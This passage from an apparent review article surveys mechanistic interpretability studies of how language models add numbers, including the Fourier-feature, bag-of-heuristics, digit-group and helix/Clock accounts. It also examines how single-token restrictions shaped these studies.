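They tested the shortest and longest waves by keeping only one at a time in the output of every MLP and attention layer. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answers had the right parity 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, the model gave the exact answer for only about 3.5% of the sums, and its answers formed a bell curve around the right one.

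### Removing the long or the short waves

A wave in a component's logits might have no effect on the final answer, so the team also removed whole groups of waves and measured the damage. Let x be the output of one MLP. Multiplying x by the output matrix W gives its logits for the numbers 0 to 520, and the Fourier transform F splits them into waves. The filter replaces x with the closest vector y whose logits contain none of the unwanted waves:

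minimise ‖x − y‖² subject to B F W y = 0

Here B selects the waves to remove. The solution is a projection that deletes the directions in x that produce those waves and leaves everything else unchanged.

A low-pass filter keeps the long, low-frequency waves and removes the short ones, while a high-pass filter does the opposite. The cutoff is k = 50, a period of 10.4, so the important period-10 wave (k = 52) is just short enough for the low-pass filter to remove. Zhou and colleagues applied each filter to all MLPs, to all attention layers, or to both. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the test sums; without a filter, accuracy is 99.7%.

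| Waves removed | From MLPs only | From attention only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (low-frequency) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short (high-frequency) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The errors fit the wave account closely. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model still gets the last digit right but misses by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. For 15 + 93, such an error would give 98, 158 or 208 instead of 108. Without short waves in the attention layers, all errors are smaller than 6, so the answer is still roughly the right size, but its last digit is often wrong.

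Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its residues. The last column of the table shows that the division is not strict, because each kind of component can partly compensate for what the other loses. Removing long waves from attention lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point when the MLPs are intact, but from 35.9% to 5.9% when long waves have also been removed from the MLPs. Removing short waves from the MLPs seems to make almost no difference while attention still has its own, but lowers accuracy by another 51 points once attention has lost them. Zhou and colleagues attributed the size estimate to the MLPs alone in their June 2024 preprint, but added in the conference version that attention contributes.

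The two filters also remove different amounts. Removing the long waves deletes about 100 of the 1,600 dimensions in each GPT-2 XL output vector, while removing the short ones deletes about 420. The study has no control that deletes the same number of random directions. For the MLPs, the size of the deletion can't explain the result, because the larger deletion did far less harm. For attention, the larger deletion did more harm, so its size could explain some of the drop to 78.4%. The small errors are better evidence of a specific effect in attention, since general damage would be unlikely to leave every answer within 5 of the correct one.

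The filter results are strong evidence that the fine-tuned model uses both long and short waves. The roles of MLPs and attention may be specific to this model. In GPT-J without fine-tuning, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads mostly move the operands to the last position and that MLPs account for most of the direct effect on the answer.

### Training with and without pretrained embeddings

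Zhou and colleagues next looked for the source of the short waves. They applied the Fourier transform separately to each entry of the embedding vectors for the numbers 0 to 520. The combined strengths of the Fourier components have spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. GPT-2 XL has similar spikes before fine-tuning, as do the pretrained models RoBERTa and Phi-2.

These spectra may directly describe the answers but not the operands. The analysis must have used GPT-2's number tokens without a leading space, because only those run unbroken to 520. All five templates put a space before each operand, so if the team tokenised the questions as printed, the operands were different tokens from those analysed.

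To test whether pretraining matters, the team trained GPT-2 XL on the same sums from random starting weights. This model went through the training data 500 times, ten times as often as the fine-tuned model, and reached 94.44% accuracy on the test sums, with 190 errors compared with the fine-tuned model's nine. Its embeddings and its components' logits had no Fourier spikes, and the MLP in layer 40 alone determined the prediction. Every answer was within 2 of the correct one, and many errors were off by exactly one. The model had apparently learned to estimate the sum precisely without working out its last digit separately.

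That makes short waves useful for these sums but not essential to most of them. With only 521 possible answers, a good estimate is often enough. GPT-2 small depended much more on its initial weights. Trained from scratch, it reached only 53.95% accuracy. The researchers then gave it GPT-2's pretrained token embeddings, kept them fixed during training, and started all other weights at random. It learned faster and reached 100% accuracy with each of five random seeds.

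The gain from 53.95% to 100% shows that pretrained embeddings contain something very useful for addition. It does not show that the waves are responsible, because the embeddings also group numbers by size, and the experiment transferred both together. A more specific test would remove the short waves from the embeddings before freezing them, but the study does not report one. In a 2025 follow-up by Zhou's group, cited by Fu and colleagues, building such waves directly into number embeddings improved the learning of arithmetic, which suggests that the waves do help.

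The conference version of the study adds that Fourier spikes appear in most layers of GPT-2 small when it has the frozen embeddings, but not when it trains from scratch. This is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and for turning vectors into logits. If the matrix has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, even random vectors will on average produce logits with the same spikes. But the peaks from random vectors would not line up with the correct answer, and the model's perfect score suggests that its own peaks do.

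Zhou and colleagues conclude that "pre-training is crucial for this mechanism". In their experiments, models without pretrained embeddings did not develop short waves. But these models trained on about 27,400 sums in which every operand and answer was a single token, so the task did not require them to treat the last digit separately. When Fu and colleagues later trained models from scratch on sums with multi-token numbers, periodic embeddings emerged without pretraining on text.

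### Another notation and multiplication

The wording of the question makes little difference. When the team also fine-tuned the model on sums in reverse Polish notation, which puts the operator last ("15,93+"), the same periods stood out in the logits of both MLPs and attention.

For multiplication, Zhou and colleagues went beyond the single-token range and allowed products up to 10,000, because limiting them to 520 would have left too few examples. The fine-tuned model reached 74.58% accuracy on the validation set. Its logits had spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, the periods of all the waves that make up a last-digit pattern.

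These spikes are harder to interpret than those in addition, because GPT-2 splits many of the products into several tokens. For example, the answer to 13 × 173 is 2249, which starts with the token 2. A wave that favours even numbers supports predicting that token, although the product is odd. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how they treated split answers or which token's logits the spectra describe. The experiment shows that periodic patterns also occur in multiplication, but not that they encode the last digit of the product.

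### Models without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could have created the mechanism or made it much cleaner, so the team also tested models that had not been fine-tuned on sums. GPT-J and Phi-2 could not do the task when given only the question, but they could with four worked examples in the prompt. The logits from their last 15 layers then had spikes at the same periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. When the models were wrong, 93% of GPT-J's answers and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10, compared with the roughly 10% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly.

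Zhou and colleagues say this "strongly suggests" that both models add with Fourier features, but they did not apply their filters to either model. The spectra show the strength of each wave but not the position of its peaks, so they cannot establish whether the waves support the right answer. Fu and colleagues have since shown that a model's number embeddings can have clear spikes even when a simple probe cannot read the residues from them. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the 2024 results on larger models as preliminary, which seems fair. GPT-J, Phi-2 and RoBERTa also use essentially the same number tokens as GPT-2, so the comparison gives little evidence about other tokenisers.

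The researchers could examine only the answers of closed models. All errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were multiples of 10, as were 87% of those by PaLM-2, an earlier Google model. The paper does not report how many errors each model made, so GPT-4's 100% could come from a handful of sums. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that Fourier features play a role in these models, because the errors resemble those of GPT-J and Phi-2.

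Errors of 10 or 100 fit the wave account, but they would also be common in a model that handles each digit separately. In the five-wave example, 98 and 118 score closest to 108. In digit-by-digit addition, forgetting to carry the 1 when adding 47 and 38 gives 75 instead of 85, which is also off by 10.

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports the same kind of error in Llama 3 8B but attributes it to the model representing numbers digit by digit. Most of the model's wrong sums were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one.

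*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) supports the digit account with interventions. It identifies separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Changing the activity of the units group changed the predicted last digit but not the others. A fault in the tens group alone would therefore produce an error that is a multiple of 10, even without a long wave that estimates the size of the sum.

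The Fourier and digit-group accounts overlap because a wave of period 10 can represent the last digit. They differ on the tens and hundreds digits. Long waves would give only the number's approximate size, while digit groups would give each digit exactly. Error patterns in closed models cannot distinguish the two accounts, since both predict errors that are multiples of 10.

Later work provided causal evidence for Fourier features in a larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that use these features to compute the sum of two numbers. The study also steered the model towards chosen answers by changing the features at that layer. This required multiplying the change by 10, which suggests that the features alone may not fully override the computation in later layers.

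## Late 2024: addition as a collection of partial rules

A few months after the Fourier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposed that language models add using many neurons that each implement a simple rule, rather than a single procedure. For example, one rule might raise the scores of 150 to 180 when the answer lies in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but together they usually give the right number the highest score. The team calls the rules heuristics and the whole collection a bag of heuristics.

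The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as released, without fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt. Every prompt had four tokens: two operands from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign, as in "226-68=". They dropped any prompt whose answer was not a single token. For Llama 3, this filter removes no addition prompts, since the largest sum is 600, but it removes about 94% of the operand pairs for multiplication.

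The search for the neurons responsible for correct answers used only prompts that the model got right. Llama 3 8B answers 97% of the additions correctly, so this excludes few sums. GPT-J answers only 23% correctly and Pythia 30%, so the evidence from these two models covers a minority of sums.

### Finding the neurons that matter

The team first patched activations in one attention head or MLP at a time. In Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough for addition. One of them attends to the first operand, one to the second and one to the operator, and each copies information from there to the last position. The MLPs at that position produce the answer from layer 16 onwards. A linear probe that chooses among 1,000 possible answers can identify the right one only at this position and in these layers.

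When the team replaced everything outside the circuit with its average output, the circuit achieved 96% of the full model's performance, averaged over the four operators. The measure is lenient because it compares the logit of the correct answer with the highest logit. A circuit can score close to 100% even if it gives a wrong number a slightly higher logit than the right one.

They then patched the MLP neurons one by one. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the score high. This gave 3,200 neurons for each operator, roughly 45% of them unique to that operator.

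### A complete map of each neuron

As in the year task, a neuron's contribution to the logit of a possible answer z is a product, except that its activation now depends on two operands, x and y:

contribution = a(x, y) × w(z)

Because every operand is a single token, all the prompts have the same length and the activation a is always at the same position. The team could therefore map a for all 301 × 301 = 90,601 pairs of operands. With one operand on each axis, many rules are visible by eye. A neuron that responds to first operands from 0 to 50 shows up as a band parallel to one axis, and a neuron that responds to answers from 240 to 270 shows up as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal.

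Because the answers are also single tokens, the logit lens gives one weight w for every number from 0 to 999. The team could write the weight for 254 into every cell whose operands add up to 254, and do the same for other sums. They could then multiply these weights by the activation map to see how much the neuron contributes to the correct answer in each cell.

From maps like these, they defined five types of rule.

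| Rule type | The neuron responds when | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the answer lies in an interval | sums from 240 to 270 |
| Residue | an operand or the answer leaves a given remainder | operands that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | given digits stand in given places | sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | both operands are equal | in subtraction, raises 0 |
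| Several results | a quotient belongs to a small set | quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Neurons that respond to a single operand often don't directly make any plausible answer more likely. They seem to supply information that neurons in later layers use.

A program then matched neurons to rules. If k sums satisfy a rule, the program takes the k sums on which the neuron is most active and checks whether at least 60% of them satisfy the rule. By this test, 91% of the important neurons follow at least one rule. However, the threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all sums have an even first operand, so a neuron with random activity would score about 50% on that rule, but close to zero on a rule for a narrow range. The labels can also be less specific than the neurons' behavior. One subtraction neuron is labeled "multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it raises most are all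 multiples of 16.

### Four weak rules and one answer

In Llama 3 8B, a neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as in 152 + 102 = 254. The answer then leaves a remainder of 4. A neuron in layer 31 responds to sums from 240 to 270 and to sums with 5 as the tens digit. It promotes 254 most strongly, followed by 255 and 253, so other components must help determine the last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a neuron in layer 19 that responds to even answers.

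In a simplified version, four rules each add one point to every number that satisfies them.

| Number | 240 to 270 | Tens digit 5 | Even | Leaves 4 when divided by 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 252 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 244 or 264 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 154 or 354 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 253 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only 254 gets all four points, but 16 other numbers below 1,000 get three. If each point added one logit, 254 would be about 2.7 times as likely as each of these numbers, but the 16 together would still be more likely than 254. If ten neurons implemented each rule and each neuron added one logit, 254 would lead each of the others by ten logits, making it about 22,000 times as likely. The account therefore requires many neurons with overlapping rules.

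The two residue rules serve the same function as Zhou and colleagues' short waves, and the range rule serves the same function as their long waves. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features but regard them as one part of a more complicated mechanism.

### What happens when the neurons are removed

The team tested the rules by setting neurons to zero. In one experiment, they zeroed all the neurons that follow a given rule, then compared 100 prompts that satisfy the rule with 100 that don't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the prompts that satisfy the rule, and by less on the others. Most answers were still correct, presumably because each prompt satisfies several rules and some neurons don't respond to every sum they should.

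In the other experiment, the team listed the rules that each prompt satisfies and, for that prompt, removed the neurons that best match those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the team examined.

The labels therefore predict quite well which neurons matter for which sums. The experiments are weaker evidence that the rules are the whole mechanism. A neuron is mostly inactive when its rule doesn't apply, so setting it to zero would change little under any account in which the active neurons compute the answer, including the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025.

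Llama 3 8B's errors are also hard to explain. The team compared 50 prompts that it got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. Together, those neurons pushed only slightly less strongly towards the correct answer than the neurons for the prompts it got right.

### Which rules need the whole number

The rules differ in how many digits they depend on. The last digit alone determines whether a number is even and what remainder it leaves when divided by 5. Among three-digit numbers, the hundreds digit alone determines whether a number is in the range 200 to 299. A range such as 240 to 270 depends on two digits, and the remainder after division by 8 depends on the last three. Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 13 depend on every digit. Llama 3 8B has a multiplication neuron of this last kind, and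 the ten answers it raises most, such as 364 and 975, are all multiples of 13.

*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that many heuristic neurons are fragments of its digit groups. The study plotted neurons' activity against the operands' digits in one position at a time, on a 10 × 10 grid. The neuron for even answers belonged to the units group, and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The check was small and done by eye, on sums chosen so that no column produced a carry. Without carries, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits in its own column, which makes separate digit groups easier to find. Digit groups also can't explain a neuron that follows a rule like divisibility by 13.

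Llama 3 8B reads an operand such as 578 as a single token, and neurons in its first MLP already respond to numbers above 100 or numbers that end in 8 using that token alone. A model that reads 578 as the tokens 5, 7 and 8 could still apply rules to its operands, but it would first have to combine the digits, because no single token contains enough information to tell that the number is above 100.

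Rules about the answer depend on the tokeniser even more directly. A neuron can raise the logits of every number from 240 to 270 only if each of those numbers is a token. A digit-token model writing 254 first chooses among ten digits, so at that point a neuron can at most raise the logit of 2. A rule that favours even answers doesn't matter until the model chooses the last digit.

Gemma 2 9B, which uses digit tokens, fits this reasoning. *Modular Arithmetic* examined the model just before it wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer. The paper found a large group of neurons sensitive to the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank sharply in the last layers, and none for the units. The tens group may help determine whether a carry will change the hundreds digit.

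Most of the rules that researchers have matched to addition neurons are about the answer. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same classification to a smaller set of important neurons in Llama 3 8B. For plain sums, they counted 2,304 matches between neurons and rules, of which 1,813 (nearly four fifths) concern the answer. The bag-of-heuristics picture therefore probably results more from the answer being a single token than from the operands being single tokens. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue more generally that a model learns to compute whatever its next token must contain. Nikankin and colleagues warn that studying models with digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

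### How the restriction came to select the models

Zhou and colleagues first chose a model, then a range of numbers that suited its tokeniser. Several later studies instead chose models whose tokenisers keep numbers whole.

In September 2025, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues asked in *All for One* how little communication between tokens a model needs for mental arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, they could block every token from receiving information about the other numbers for the first 15 layers. The last token then needed only two layers to collect the operands, and the rest of the calculation took place at that token. On sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, this restricted model kept 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues had already found two of the heads that fetched operands.

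The team says the study's biggest limitation is its dependence on a "cooperative" tokeniser, one that gives each number its own token. They left out Qwen and Gemma for this reason. This affects the main finding because the early layers are a natural place to combine the pieces of a split number. If 578 is split into three tokens, 15 layers without communication between tokens may be too many. Alternatively, the last token might collect the digits one by one, and the finding could still hold with more attention heads involved.

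Naganna and colleagues stated the same criterion in July 2026. They chose three Llama 3 models because the tokenisers have a token for every integer from 0 to 999, which avoided the complications of multi-token numbers. Their main finding is that plain sums, word problems and Python code share a small set of heuristic neurons. When a model failed on a plain sum but solved the same problem in code or words, the team copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

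The team concludes that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The copying experiment alone can't establish this, because the copied neurons help produce the answer, so copying them would supply the right answer whatever had caused the failure.

Other studies present the restriction as standard practice. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, limited operands and answers to single tokens "following prior works". Of their three models, only Llama 3.1 8B did the arithmetic task. They found that one circuit can combine the mechanisms of two unrelated tasks and still score well on both, so a high score does not show that a model has a single mechanism. They also compared five variants of the addition task to look for different mechanisms, all using single-token numbers.

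*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) draws operands from 1 to 999 and keeps only sums from 200 to 999, so it can treat the model's first output token as the complete answer. This excludes about 52% of the possible operand pairs, mostly because their sums are 1,000 or more. The model's accuracy of about 99% applies to the remaining pairs.

These studies at least state the restriction. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025, and only 11 mentioned how their models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that keep numbers whole with models that split them into digits, without noting the difference, and 20 tested only one kind without giving a reason.

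## 2025: the helix account of adding numbers below 100

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number as a point on a helix, a curve that circles while it advances, and add two numbers by combining their angles. Similarly, a clock's hour hand that starts at 9 and moves 5 hours reaches 2. A few months earlier, Nikankin and colleagues had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and reached almost the opposite conclusion, that language models add without any single algorithm.

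The study used all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%, and all three did worse on large operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark started with bare sums as prompts, but accuracy rose considerably when they put a short instruction first ("Output ONLY a number." for GPT-J and Pythia). GPT-J had got only 23% right in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used bare sums with operands up to 300.

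### Nine coordinates for a number

GPT-J's number vectors have two kinds of structure after the first layer. A Fourier transform shows spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, much like those that Zhou and colleagues had found. The vectors for 0 to 99 also lie roughly in order of size along their main direction of variation. (The order breaks at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark give as a reason for keeping to two-digit operands.) The helix formula combines the two:

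h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here a is the number and h(a) is the residual stream at its token, a vector with 4,096 entries. The first entry of B(a) is the linear term, which grows with a. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and as a increases, that position completes one turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, depending on the pair. The matrix C, which is the same for every number at a given layer, turns the nine coordinates of B(a) into a vector with 4,096 entries.

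With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spring. With four, the circles share a single linear direction, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix. They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum, and added 100 because it was also strong there and because people write numbers in base 10.

The number 93 has these coordinates:

| Term | Position on the circle | Coordinates |
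|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 93 |
| Period 2 | half a turn (180°) | −1, 0 |
| Period 5 | three fifths of a turn (216°) | −0.81, −0.59 |
| Period 10 | three tenths of a turn (108°) | −0.31, 0.95 |
| Period 100 | 93 hundredths of a turn (334.8°) | 0.90, −0.43 |

The numbers 83 and 93 have the same position on the three small circles and differ only in the linear term and on the large circle. From 93 to 94, the linear term and the position on the large circle hardly change, but the positions on the small circles change a lot. The sine of period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the formula has eight useful coordinates.

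Linear regression finds the matrix C that brings the formula closest to the model's actual vectors. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first operand doesn't depend on the second, and the fit at each layer has to describe only 100 points. Nine functions are flexible enough that a close fit alone would be weak evidence, although they can't fit 100 arbitrary points exactly.

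### Putting the fitted vector back into the model

To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated activation patching with the fitted vector in place of a real one, for example with the helix's version of 15. They compared the helix with four alternatives:

- the actual vector for the number, which shows the largest effect one could reasonably expect
- a PCA version of that vector, reduced to its nine strongest directions of variation
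- the four circles without the linear term
- a polynomial in a, with powers up to a⁹

They then repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table shows how much the actual vector raised the correct answer's logit, and what share of that rise each substitute achieved. Each figure comes from the layer where the effect was largest.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Rise with the actual vector |
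|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% | 0.98 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% | 6.70 |

On addition problems, the helix recovers 86% of the actual vector's effect, PCA recovers 74%, and the polynomial, a smooth curve that does not have to repeat, recovers 37%. The helix's lead over PCA is a strong result because PCA keeps as much of the variation between vectors as any nine directions can. The helix keeps less of that variation but more of what is needed for addition.

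The circles alone reach 82%, so the linear term adds little. It is mostly redundant in this range because every number from 0 to 99 already has its own position on the period-100 circle. The evidence that GPT-J uses circles for addition is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it needs the whole helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls to test whether the helix formula is flexible enough to imitate any set of vectors. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still beat PCA. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no relevant effect on the answer. A formula that flexible should have worked as well on the shuffled numbers.

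They also fitted a simpler helix, with a single period of 100, to all numbers that don't end in 3, then checked where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 fell on it. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. The curve seems to be continuous, but every left-out number had neighbours on both sides, so the test doesn't show whether the helix fits numbers beyond 99.

In the ablation test, deleting only the helix directions from the vector damaged addition about as much as removing the entire vector. Patching had shown that the helix is nearly enough for addition, and ablation shows that GPT-J also needs it. The patching results also held for the second operand in GPT-J. In Pythia and Llama, the helix and the circles beat the other fits in most comparisons.

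### Other tasks use other parts of the vector

PCA beats the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number vectors may contain structure that the helix misses.

The design of the prompts supports this conclusion more strongly than the paper suggests. In four of the five extra tasks, the prompt is identical to the addition prompt up to and including the number a. GPT-J computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it, so the vector at a must be the same too. Yet the helix recovers 86% of that vector's effect in addition and only 66% in multiplication by 1.5. The vector must therefore contain information outside the helix that GPT-J uses much more in multiplication than in addition.

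In integer division by 5, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix. That makes sense, because the quotient depends on the number's size, which a smooth curve captures. The result for x − a = 0 is more surprising, because the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix and PCA both recover only about 70% of the effect. The parity effects are too small to rank the fits, as even the actual vector raises the right answer's logit by less than one.

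### Adding by rotation

The Clock algorithm comes from research on small models trained only on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach some limit P. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the algorithm geometrically. Each number a becomes an angle of a/P of a full turn. Adding the angles adds the numbers, and passing the top of the circle corresponds to starting again from 0. The small models do this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency.

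Ordinary addition does not start again at any limit, but the same trick works on each circle of the helix. For 15 + 93 = 108, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Total | Angle of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° | 0° |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | 216° |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | 288° |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 388.8° | 28.8° |

Angles that differ by 360° are equivalent, so the last two columns agree in every row. The numbers 8 and 108 have the same four angles and differ only in the linear term.

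The difficulty is that the model has cosines and sines to work with, not angles. It can add the linear terms directly, since 15 + 93 is already the right answer. Adding two cosines, however, does not give the cosine of the sum. On the period-100 circle, the cosines of 15 and 93 are 0.59 and 0.90, which add up to 1.49, more than any cosine can be. The angle-addition identities give the correct values:

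cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = 0.588 × 0.905 − 0.809 × (−0.426) ≈ 0.88

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = 0.809 × 0.905 + 0.588 × (−0.426) ≈ 0.48

These are the cosine and sine of 28.8°, the angle of 108. Every product in the identities multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other. Attention heads can bring both operands to the same position, but the residual stream only adds the heads' outputs, so another component must multiply the values. The MLPs are the natural candidates.

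GPT-J also represents numbers along a line, but Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this line is too imprecise for addition. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 and obtained an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers along this line, fewer than 20% of sums below 100 came out right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The fit leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained, which for the numbers from 0 to 99 means a typical error of about 1.6. That is too much to tell 71 from 72, whereas a circle of period 2 separates them as widely as possible.

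### The stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the algorithm in detail only in GPT-J, whose MLPs have a simpler design than Llama's. In their proposed algorithm, the model first represents a and b as helices at their own tokens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then move both helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix of a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

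GPT-J has 448 attention heads, but patching only the 20 most important at the last token restores 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 carry the operands. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, read the sum at the last token and write it to the logits. The remaining four, in layers 15 to 18, carry a mixture of operands and sum. To check these roles, the researchers restricted each head's output to the helices it was supposed to carry, and the heads kept almost 80% of their combined effect.

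The MLPs matter more. Eleven of the 28, all between layers 14 and 27, are enough to reproduce 95% of the effect of the full set. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix of a + b fits the output increasingly well, and most of the effect on the answer passes through later layers. From layer 19 onwards, the fit gets worse and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. At some layers, the nine-coordinate helix of a + b is a better substitute for the last token's vector than 27 PCA directions are.

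The researchers then studied individual neurons. About 1% of them (4,587) were enough for 80% accuracy when every other neuron was held at its average. They described the input to each of these neurons as a function of the two operands, a and b, and their sum, using linear terms and waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with these descriptions preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The neurons depended mainly on the waves in a and b in the earlier MLPs, and on the waves in a + b in the later ones.

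This evidence establishes the order of events quite well. The operands arrive, their sum appears as a helix, and later layers read it out. The evidence is much weaker on how the model gets the sum. If a model stores numbers as helices, the answer will have a helix however the model found it, even if it used a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless take the answer helix as "compelling evidence" that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

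They suspect that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities but could not isolate that computation in the model. They add that the researchers who first described the Clock algorithm in small models could not isolate it either.

Other procedures can work on the same circles, such as the Pizza algorithm, which some one-layer models use. If a model adds two points on a circle, the result points along the average of their angles or in the opposite direction. An MLP can double that angle to get the angle of the sum, without first multiplying values from the two operands. Finding circles before and after the MLPs therefore doesn't show which of the two algorithms a model uses.

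More than half of GPT-J's wrong answers are numbers. Of these, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. If the model were making these errors by failing to carry the 1, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference, which counts against this explanation.

The paper attributes the errors to the last stage instead. The strongest wave in GPT-J's logits usually has a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also get high scores. The logits also tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the model's answer is more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

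### Rotation and rules

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents the Clock and the bag of heuristics as opposing evidence on the old question of whether language models calculate or match patterns. The Clock account predicts that the important neurons follow regular waves in a, b or a + b, with the few periods that make up the helix, while the heuristics account allows them to follow unrelated rules.

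Many neurons fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 5 in a + b. Its activation function suppresses low inputs, so the neuron is active mainly when the sum leaves a certain remainder after division by 5. The classification program that Nikankin and colleagues used would label this a residue rule. Most neuron descriptions in the helix study combine several periods, which may partly explain why a single neuron can take part in several heuristics, as Naganna and colleagues note.

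Ranges are harder to reconcile with the helix. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 50 also peaks at 150, while a neuron that follows the rule "40 to 60" responds only in that range. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B seems to combine the two. It responds to sums with 5 as the tens digit, a pattern that recurs every 100 numbers, and also to sums from 240 to 270. A period-100 wave alone could not single out that range, so the neuron also needs a signal that tracks size, such as the linear term or a longer wave.

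The two studies also place the errors at a similar stage. Nikankin and colleagues attribute Llama 3 8B's errors to weaker promotion of the right answer, and Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's to the step from the answer helix to the logits. In both cases, the model seems to have most of what it needs but fails to promote the right number strongly enough.

Both accounts can be true, because the helix describes what information the neurons read and write, while the rules describe when each neuron is active. It is still disputed whether the neurons together perform a general rotation, which would work for any pair of angles, or cover the sums with many separate cases. Settling this for GPT-J would require identifying the missing computation in MLPs 14 to 18.

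### Why Llama matters

In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix of a works well at the operand's token, but at the last token the helix of a + b explains the model's answers much less well than it does in GPT-J or Pythia. Llama gets 98% of the sums right, while the other two miss about a fifth, so the account is weakest for the most accurate model. Llama is also the model that most later arithmetic studies use. If Llama adds differently, the Clock may describe only how weaker or older models add.

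In a blog post accompanying the study, Kantamneni and Tegmark say that models probably combine several algorithms. They suggest that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two versions of their input, favour methods that simpler MLPs don't use. This explanation is a little odd. The angle-addition identities consist of products, which a gated MLP can compute directly, so one would expect gating to make a clock easier to build.

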